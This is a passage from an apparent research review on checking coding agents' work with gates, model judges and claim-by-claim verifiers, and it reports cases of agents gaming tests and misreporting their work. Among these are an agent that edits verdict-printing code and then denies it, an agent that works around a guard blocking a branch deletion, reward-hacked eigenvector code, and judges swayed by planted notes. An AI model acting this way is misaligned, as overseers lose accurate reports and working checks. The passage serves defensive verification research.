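In another loop, a gate meant to catch invented legal citations itself made the collection empty. It built its search pattern from a list of known law reports, scanned the document for matches and checked each match against the same list. An invented citation to a report that was not on the list did not match the pattern. The gate found no citations to check, so it passed the document.

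The remedy is for a gate to confirm that the thing it checks exists before checking anything else about it. The accounting gate now confirms that all the original transactions are still there, so it also catches a worker that deletes only some of them. Deciding how much must be present takes judgement, because requiring too much would reject legitimate work.

The second defect is self-attestation, in which the worker being checked supplies the answer. Requiring the subject to exist doesn't help with this. Suppose a gate requires at least 200 passing tests but takes the number from a results file that the worker wrote. The file exists, but the worker can write any number in it. The gate should run the tests and count the passes itself.

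The three cases that Bhardwaj and colleagues report were in the software around the gates, and the worker did not supply the answer in any of them. A log entry was supposed to record which gate had decided a task, but the harness took the gate's identity from the gate itself. A rule required every pass to come with an explanation, but the explanation's own code determined whether it was empty. A test of an installer used a stand-in for Python that accepted every installation, so the test kept passing while the installer failed on the many real systems that refuse the kind of installation it attempted.

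The researchers advise, "never ask the subject a question you can answer yourself". Two commercial coding agents found these three cases while auditing code they had not written. The cases show that the defect occurs, but not how often.

### 47 defects, then none, then 23%

To measure how often their gates accepted bad work, Bhardwaj and colleagues took work that a gate had passed, damaged it and ran the gate again. Simple programs made most of the damaged versions by emptying files or replacing their contents with blanks or filler. Five coding agents wrote subtler versions. They saw the task's stated purpose but not the gate, and had to satisfy the wording of the requirement while defeating its aim. Some kept the heading of a contract clause and reversed the obligation under it. Another wrote a test that neither imported nor checked anything.

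This exposed 47 defects in gates that had passed review and shipped. The researchers attribute all of them to vacuity, but their breakdown includes different kinds of failure. In 20 cases a gate accepted damaged work, and in another 14 it still did so after a partial repair. In 11 a gate reported that it could not judge work it should have rejected, and in two it rejected correct work.

The measuring software had similar faults. At first it could load only one kind of gate, so it covered 34 loops and silently skipped many others. After the researchers fixed that, 84 of 233 test cases came back as "could not judge", mostly because gates returned that result for empty or malformed files. The calculation excluded these cases, which were the hard ones, so the false accept rate looked perfect.

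After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work and rejected none of 62 correct ones. With samples of that size, the true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as 1.8%, and that of wrong rejections as high as 5.8%. The researchers had also used these same cases to repair the gates, so the results mainly show that they had fixed the faults these cases could reveal.

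They then left the gates unchanged and damaged the work in a new way, removing its content but keeping its structure, which left documents with only headings and programs with empty functions. The gates accepted 14 of the 60 damaged pieces (23.3%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 35%) and rejected none of the 35 correct ones.

The first count had been 21 of 67. The researchers compared all 21 with the loops' requirements and found that seven were not defects. One loop, for example, required that no test contain a fixed delay. Emptying the tests removed the delays, so the gate correctly passed them.

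Three of the 14 came from an incomplete repair. The researchers had earlier fixed a gate that accepted an operations manual with all its headings and no text, but they had not fixed three others with the same fault. One of those accepted a data-processing agreement that contained only headings.

| Test | Damaged work accepted | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| After repair, on the cases that guided the repairs | 0 of 209 | 0 of 62 |
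| Same gates, on a new kind of damage | 14 of 60 | 0 of 35 |

Neither result measures how often a gate would pass a coding agent's real mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the tasks, wrote the gates and designed most of the damage, and the lead researcher founded the company that develops the software. Only 13 of the 69 loops ask for Python code, and many of the rest concern contracts, accounts or clinical notes. The new damage also targeted a weakness that the first round could not expose. Comparing the two rows is more useful than either rate, because it shows how much a perfect score can depend on old test cases. A team can repeat the exercise with little effort by testing its gates on a kind of fault that it did not use when fixing them.

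### What repeated attempts do to the error rate

A gate that rarely passes wrong work can still be likely to let it through when a loop gives the agent several attempts, because one mistaken pass ends the loop. Suppose every attempt is wrong and each passes with chance a, independently of the others. The gate rejects all n attempts with chance (1 − a)^n, so wrong work gets through with chance 1 − (1 − a)^n. If a is 5%, that chance is about 23% after five attempts and 40% after ten, the limit in most of the loops. Two teams with the same agent and gate can therefore have very different error rates because one allows more attempts.

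The formula assumes that the worker never gets the task right. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) covers the case in which some attempts are correct. If the attempts are independent, the share of accepted work that is wrong is the chance that an attempt is both wrong and accepted, divided by the chance that an attempt is accepted at all. Take a gate that passes 5% of wrong work and 90% of correct work:

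- If 70% of attempts are correct, 1.5% of attempts are wrong and accepted, and 63% are correct and accepted. About 2.3% of the accepted work is wrong.
- If only 5% of attempts are correct, the figures are 4.75% and 4.5%, and about half of the accepted work is wrong.

Raising the attempt limit doesn't change these shares. More runs end in acceptance, but on very hard tasks most of the additional accepted work is wrong.

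Real attempts are rarely independent. A gate that follows fixed rules returns the same verdict for the same work, so a worker gains nothing by resubmitting the same mistake. Suppose a 5% rate means that one kind of mistake in twenty always passes, and the worker keeps making the kind it started with. The chance that a mistake gets through then stays at 5% however many times the worker tries, so the formula overstates the danger.

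A gate is more likely to accept unfinished work if the worker learns what the gate looks for. A worker that reads "heading missing" in a rejection can add a heading with no text under it. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest measuring whether the false accept rate rises from one attempt to the next, but they did not have enough data to do so.

Requiring the same work to pass several gates, by contrast, reduces false accepts, but here too shared blind spots matter. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives an artificial example in which half of the work is wrong and each gate passes 30% of the wrong work on average. If the gates erred independently, only 0.24% of the work that passed five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between the gates' verdicts on wrong work, the figure is 4.7%, about twenty times as high. The mistakes that get past the first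 gates are the ones such gates tend to miss, so each further gate catches a smaller share of them.

If some mistakes fool every gate, adding gates can't bring the error rate below a certain level. For example, if half of the work is wrong and a tenth of the mistakes fool every gate, at least 9% of the accepted work will be wrong. Han recommends looking for a different kind of evidence, such as a tool's output or another model family, before adding more gates of the same kind.

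### Requiring both a gate and a judge

Some requirements are hard to write as a rule, and a team may want a model judge for those. Bhardwaj and colleagues show how to add one without making false accepts more likely, however bad the judge is. The harness accepts work only if both the gate and the judge pass it, so the judge can't let through anything the gate would have rejected.

If the gate passes 5 of 100 wrong pieces of work and the judge alone would pass 60, requiring both lets through at most 5. A worker that hides a message in its files to persuade the judge gains nothing unless the work also passes the gate.

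Requiring the judge's approval as well as the gate's can't reduce false rejects. If the gate rejects 10 of 100 correct pieces of work and the judge would reject 20, together they reject between 20 and 30, depending on how many pieces both would reject. If either approval were enough, adding the judge couldn't increase false rejects, but an easily fooled judge could approve bad work that the gate had rejected. Bounded Loops therefore rules out combining them that way.

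This guarantee applies only to a fixed piece of work. In a loop, a false reject sends correct work back to the agent, which may break it and then get the broken version past both checks. The earlier example, with 70% of attempts correct, roughly shows what a judge adds if its mistakes are unrelated to the gate's. The acceptance rates in the second and third rows come from the reviewers that Cuadron and Gupta tested.

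| Checks | Accepted work that is wrong | Average attempts per acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Gate alone | 2.3% | 1.6 |
| Gate and a judge that passes 92% of correct and 77% of wrong work (Claude Opus 5.5) | 2.0% | 1.7 |
| Gate and a judge that passes 42% of correct and 40% of wrong work (GPT-6 Astra) | 2.2% | 3.7 |

The last judge more than doubles the number of attempts and prevents almost no errors. A judge that passed wrong work more often than correct work would make the accepted work worse. Han finds a similar danger in long chains of checks. If wrong work that nearly always passes is more common than correct work that nearly always passes, each added check eventually removes more good work than bad. A team should therefore measure how often a judge rejects correct work before adding it, even though the judge can't weaken the gate.

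### Rerunning every check from a clean state

An independent gate can still mislead if it runs on leftover files or an old build, or if an agent misreports its result. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project that guards against this by ignoring any evidence an agent produces about its own work. Before new work is merged, a separate agent rebuilds everything from scratch and reruns every check. It also compares the resulting programs bit for bit with the first agent's, and often writes an extra counterexample.

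The project builds software that checks the answers of solvers, programs that search for a solution to a set of logical constraints. Anyone can test a solution that a solver finds, but when the solver reports that none exists, there is nothing to test, so the project requires a step-by-step proof that a small checker can confirm. Agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, and people reviewed only the specifications.

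Rerunning a bad check doesn't make it better. One component failed four of six independent reviews, although its own validation program had reported full success every time. The reviewers found the faults by constructing specific counterexamples. Even the agent that combined the work once ran a comparison that compared no files, because it had the file names wrong. The comparison tested nothing, like the gate that approved empty books, though the agent noticed and reported the mistake itself.

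To test the project's defences, Philipp planted faults and counted how many the automatic checks let through.

| Planted fault | Planted | Let through before repairs |
|---|---|---|
| False proof | 5 | 0 |
| Fault in the translation from program to solver query | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden instruction to skip part of a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that cannot fail | 7 | 7 |
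| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

The checkers backed by mathematical proofs did not fail, but the ordinary scripts that policed the agents let some faults through. For example, the script protecting the specifications blocked changes made with editing tools but not those made with shell commands. After repairs, the checks stopped every planted fault, but the repairs targeted those same faults, as with the 209 cases in Bounded Loops.

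One incident shows why the project inspects the files directly. An agent told to attack the system changed the code that prints the verdict, then stated in its final report that it had created nothing. In another case, a guard blocked an agent on a legitimate clean-up job from deleting a leftover branch, so the agent tried a different command that the guard did not cover. A separate permission system stopped it. The guards run under the same user account as the agents, so a determined agent could still disable them. The project therefore only partly meets the condition that a worker must be unable to write to its gate.

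The agent that reruns the checks is also usually another copy of the same model. A fresh context and a clean build remove stale results and false reports, but Philipp acknowledges that they don't make the two agents' errors independent. The paper gives no total time for the reruns, but checking the solver's answers for one part of the work took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as the original verification.

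### Faults that no rule covers

Even a gate with no bugs, run from a clean state, checks only what its rule expresses. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to answer a question in four steps, starting from a person's birthplace and ending with the name of an explorer's son. The agent found the birthplace but picked the wrong navigator in the second step, and the third step built on that mistake. The gates required each step to return an answer of the right type that appeared in one of the retrieved texts. Every answer the agent found met those rules, including the wrong navigator.

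They describe a similar fault in code. An agent fixes a program that drops the time zone from its timestamps. Each edit passes its own test, but together the edits break three tests written for the old format. A gate that runs only the new tests would accept the work.

Rules that stand in for a judgement are especially easy to satisfy with bad work. One gate in Bounded Loops checks that text is readable by requiring an average of no more than 25 words per sentence, which short sentences of nonsense would satisfy. One specification in Philipp's project requires that the checker never accept a false proof, but a checker that also rejected some valid proofs would meet it.

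Afoud and Wu suggest using a judge during development to find such gaps, then writing a rule for each mistake it catches repeatedly. In their pilot, a judge noticed that the agent had submitted a placeholder instead of an answer, which all seven answer gates had accepted. A three-line rule was enough to catch this mistake from then on. The pilot had only 47 runs of a small model answering questions, and eight of its nine corrections came from gates. It is weak evidence about the right balance between gates and judges for coding agents, whose subtler mistakes may be harder to turn into rules.

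A gate that never reads the agent's account doesn't check whether that account is true. If the next developer relies on the account, somebody still has to compare it with the record of the run.

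## Verifiers that check a report claim by claim

Comparing a work report with the record of the run is slow for a person, because a report contains about six checkable claims and the evidence for each may be anywhere in hundreds of tool calls. Three systems from October and November 2026 automate some of this work. FaithDetector tests the agent's statements against the existing record, while Agent-as-a-Verifier also runs new checks on the finished work. Sauron starts from a list of requirements and decides separately whether each one was met.

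### Testing the report against the record

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the trajectory up to that point, but nothing that happened later, such as a user's complaint. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each one with the trajectory, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, giving an excerpt, the evidence and a reason. Its instructions draw on the categories of false claim the researchers had found in challenged reports.

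For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They ran both methods on 419 of their randomly sampled reports and scored 2,356 claims from 409 of those reports.

| | FaithDetector | Same model, plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
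| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. Precision is the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the method flagged. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. A checker that flagged no claims would have a macro-F1 of about 44%.

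Most of the 12.6-point improvement comes from higher recall, since FaithDetector missed 63 unfaithful claims, compared with 195 for the plain question. In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. Only FaithDetector detected the difference. The experiment can't show how much the categories contributed, because the two methods also differed in other ways, such as the required output format.

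Two of the researchers assigned the labels by reading the same kind of records as FaithDetector. If a record makes a broken fix look sound, the researchers and the detector may both call the claim faithful, which counts as a correct answer. The scoring excludes claims that the records could not settle. The 93% therefore measures FaithDetector's agreement with careful readers of the records, which may be higher than its agreement with the actual state of the code. Yang and colleagues don't report what a check costs.

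### From claims to new checks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, describe a system that can also run programs in the finished workspace. Six model roles do the work, and a fixed program combines their results:

1. An extractor lists the claims on which the agent's result depends and records which claims rely on which others. It finishes before any check runs, so the results can't influence what it lists.
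2. A compiler turns each claim into obligations, which are conditions that a check can settle. It marks whether an old record is enough to settle a condition or whether the evidence must come from the delivered work. It also marks whether the condition is essential or advisory.
3. A critic looks for a situation in which every condition holds but the claim is false, or the claim is true but a condition fails. The compiler then repairs the list. If the critic still objects after four rounds, the claim stays unverified.
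4. For each condition, an oracle proposes a procedure, such as a test or a calculation, and an executor runs it.
5. A judger reviews whether the procedure was suitable and whether the executor followed it. It can order up to three reruns.

The fixed program then gives the final claim, that the work meets the task, one of five verdicts, so no model can award a pass by itself. The claim is "refuted" if a conclusive check shows that an essential condition fails. It is "verified" if every condition holds, or "supported" if every condition holds but some of the evidence is weaker, such as a reading of the code. It is "partial" if some conditions were impossible to check and the rest hold, and "unverified" if a check crashed or the result rests only on old records.

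Refuting an intermediate claim does not refute the final one, so the system can accept the work and still show which part of the agent's argument was false.

### Results on finished runs and inside a working agent

Sun and colleagues first used the system to choose the best of five recorded attempts at each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. They rebuilt each finished workspace by replaying the agent's commands. The system picked a passing attempt for 80 tasks. LLM-as-a-Verifier, which scores attempts from the record alone, picked one for 74 tasks with the same model and about 78 in its best published configuration.

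The choice mattered for only 36 tasks, because for each of the other 53, the attempts had all passed or all failed. On those 36, the scores were 30, 24 and about 28. When attempts tied for first place, the scoring gave credit if any of them had passed. This probably favours a system with a few verdict levels over one with finely graded scores.

Choosing among five attempts is easier than deciding whether to accept a single one, and the study gives no overall false accept rate. In two of the six misses, the system verified a failed attempt because its checks took the agent's own output as the correct answer. One of these tasks was to recover a damaged database, and the verifier checked the contents against the agent's repaired copy. A stronger model made the same mistake on this task. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same kind of self-attestation in their harness.

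In two other tasks, the verifier wrongly rejected the only passing attempt by applying an instruction too literally. It rejected one program because it imported a standard Python module that was not among the three the task named. In the last two tasks, the verifier could not run the decisive checks.

The researchers also attached the verifier to a working agent, which submitted claims as it went and received any counterexamples the verifier found. On two of the three benchmarks, the harness sent the agent back up to three times if it tried to finish without a final verdict. The agent and the verifier both used GPT-5.6 Luna.

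| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with the verifier | Solved only with / only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 / 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 / 6 |
| CyberGym (inputs that crash vulnerable programs) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 / 3 |

The agent attempted each task only once with the verifier and once without it. Across the three benchmarks, it solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and 9 only without it. If the verifier made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand experiments, so the overall gain is probably real. But the agent took about ten times as long with the verifier, and it did not get extra time or a second attempt when working alone. Some of the gain may come from the extra work rather than from the quality of the checks.

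Checking a finished attempt took tens of minutes, while producing it took about three minutes and cost $0.02. Such a long check is hard to justify for routine tasks, but it may be reasonable for a change where a mistake would have serious consequences.

### A rewarded solution that broke the requirement

One of the recorded attempts passed the benchmark's tests but did not meet the task's stated condition. The task was to find the dominant eigenvector of a small matrix faster than NumPy, a standard numerical library. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a vector v that A only stretches or shrinks, meaning Av = λv for some number λ. The dominant eigenvector is the one whose λ has the largest magnitude. The task required Av and λv to agree within a small tolerance.

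For a 2 × 2 matrix with a and b in its top row, the agent's code usually calculated v as (b, λ − a). This is correct in exact arithmetic, but a computer keeps only about 16 significant digits. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found a matrix in which a was about −5 × 10²³ and the bottom row held numbers smaller than 1. The values of λ and a were too close to tell apart at that precision, so the code calculated λ − a as exactly 0 and returned (−1, 0). The second entries of Av and λv were then 0.53 and 0, when they should have been equal.

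The benchmark's correctness tests used only one random matrix of each size. Its speed test used 100 more per size without checking the answers, so the solution earned full marks. NumPy handled the verifier's matrix correctly, which shows the requirement was achievable.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. That may be too strong, because the input is extreme and the fault could be an ordinary numerical bug. But the same condition had already failed on a 2 × 2 matrix in the agent's own stress test, and the agent delivered the code anyway. A careful reader of the trajectory could have found that warning. The new check added a specific input that anyone can rerun.

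### A separate verdict for each requirement

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a verifier that starts from criteria people have written for the task. An investigating model searches the agent's trajectory and the final files, then proposes findings, each with a pointer to its source. A separate step retrieves that source. A program compares exact values with the source, while findings that need interpretation go to another model, which sees only the finding and the cited passage and decides whether the passage supports it. Sauron marks a criterion as met only if verified findings support that verdict, and it keeps a record of the evidence.

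This checks the reviewer's claims as well as the agent's. In one example, a criterion required a saved spending total to match the account data. The report file gave $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but the trajectory showed that the agent had retrieved a figure of $1,832.48. Sauron marked that criterion unmet and judged the others separately, such as whether the savings goal was right.

The main test used personal-assistant tasks, such as auditing subscriptions, so the results may not carry over to code. On 2,586 criteria from 100 tasks, Sauron reached an F1 of 0.96 for finding unmet criteria, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, the strongest alternative. Sauron cost $298, or about $3 per task, while Gandalf cost $388. On a smaller test set, turning off the checks on the investigator's findings cut the cost by 40% but lowered F1 by 0.03. Removing access to the trajectory lowered F1 by 0.15.

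Sauron's verdicts differed from the human labels on 65 criteria, and in 48 of these it applied the criterion more strictly than the human labelers did. One criterion gave a billing date as May 22, 2026, and Sauron rejected a report that gave it as "May 22". Agent-as-a-Verifier made the same kind of mistake with the imported module. Splitting a task into small conditions makes each one easier to check, but it also creates more chances to reject good work over a detail.

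In the test closest to coding, Sauron and Gandalf checked 31 recorded attempts to fix software issues, without access to the code's final state. Sauron identified 43% of the places where annotators had marked an error, compared with 24% for Gandalf, but it gave both the right place and the right type for only 10% of the errors. Running Sauron cost about $5.70 per recording across the full set of 148, which also included other kinds of task.

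### What old records and new checks can establish

A verifier can use existing records, but not a new test run, to settle a claim about what the agent did, such as "I ran the tests". Such records are also enough to check some claims that work was delivered. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent said its fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had been merged more than an hour before the fix existed.

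A verifier has to search the whole record before concluding that something never happened. Sauron checks every recorded tool call before it accepts that a particular tool was never used. Even when the record lacks a direct observation, other evidence may be enough to support a claim. FaithDetector objected to a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards. But the file had been absent before, the installation had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. Agent-as-a-Verifier once rejected a correct attempt because no output showed a package's version number, although other records established the version.

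A claim that a fix works often needs a new check. In the Django case described earlier, Gao had to call the flush method on its own to expose a broken repair that passed the official test.

The new check also has to isolate the operation it is meant to test. When Gao removed the explicit flush call from the official test, the correct repairs still passed, because Python also flushed the stream when it discarded the wrapper object. The test failed only once Gao kept the object alive. A verifier could therefore run a new test and still credit the method for a flush that happened during clean-up.

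Comparing the record of a run with its final state can reveal problems that neither shows alone. Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in recorded runs, including cases in which a tool reported saving a value that was missing from the final state. Sauron caught every such case with no false alarms. Gandalf, even with the full trajectory, flagged the unaltered runs slightly more often than the faulty ones. Across all 13 kinds of planted fault, Sauron detected 97% and wrongly flagged 2% of the unaltered runs, at $0.21 and 30 seconds per check. Because the researchers designed these faults, Sauron may detect a smaller share of the mistakes that agents make in practice.

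### Requirements that the report never mentions

A checker that starts from the report can't test what the report leaves out, and every statement in an incomplete report could be true. In one of the security audits that Smyth and colleagues studied, the agent listed the areas it had covered but didn't mention 25 files it had never opened.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents' reports leave out. They took facts from the records of 37 coding tasks, such as failed attempts and remaining risks, and turned them into 4,799 questions. A model scored 92.7% when it read the full record and 52.0% when it read only the agent's reports and the user's instructions. The gap was still 34.8 points at the end of the 30 tasks in which the agent's fix passed the hidden tests. Reading everything shown in the terminal raised the score to 73.6%.

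Many of these facts would not matter to a reviewer, but some clearly would. In one Django task, the agent discovered that with certain custom user models, changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of logging them out. Its reports did not convey this. When Xu and colleagues counted only questions that two models rated as relevant to supervision, the gap was still about 36 points.

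More than half of the gap came from things that the reports mentioned in too little detail. One agent reported that it had tested with a fake version of a database tool, but it didn't identify the two test scripts or explain what each one did. A claim checker would have no reason to flag that sentence. To get the missing details, a reviewer has to know what to ask. The agents could answer 93.6% of the questions when asked directly, which fits Greenblatt's experience that they readily admit to unfinished work.

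Checking claims could make this problem worse if developers train agents on the results. An agent that loses marks only for false claims can improve its score by saying less. Yang and colleagues suggest testing a scoring system on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. The accurate report should get the best score. They also warn that agents may learn to evade an imperfect detector.

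Agent-as-a-Verifier does not rely on the agent's report for its final verdict. One model writes the acceptance conditions from the task and basic information about the starting state, without seeing the report or the agent's changes, so the agent can't reduce the task to "the provided tests pass". Sauron's criteria serve the same purpose.

These lists can still be incomplete. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to find the fifth most similar document to a query and chose the wrong one. The stronger of two verifier models did not list the correct ranking as a condition. It checked only that the delivered file matched the result the agent had reported during its run. The verifier missed the error, but it avoided a false accept because another check was unavailable and it therefore returned "partial".

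### Whether the claims narrow the search

FaithDetector starts from the agent's claims, which necessarily limits what it examines. It is less clear that claims do any harm when a verifier must also list the task's requirements. Zhang and colleagues found only small and inconsistent differences between critics that started from the task and critics that also followed up the agent's claims.

A more serious risk is that a stated conclusion changes how the verifier weighs its evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could run code and inspect the finished work. They added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict from the judge's. In the worst case, the note overturned 40% of verdicts that had been correct. In 67 to 75% of such reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated,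 reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

On most of the datasets, judges were more easily persuaded to reject good work than to accept bad work. On SWE-bench Verified, they were more easily persuaded to accept bad work, which is the more worrying error when agents falsely claim to have finished.

An agent's report probably has less influence than an expert's verdict. When Brown and colleagues placed the note among the agent's messages, it had about half the effect. In a related test, a statement that an error was present swayed the judge much more than a request to check for that error. A harness could therefore turn "the migration copied every row" into "did the migration copy every row?" before passing it to the verifier. It could also withhold the report until the verifier has recorded its findings on the task's requirements.
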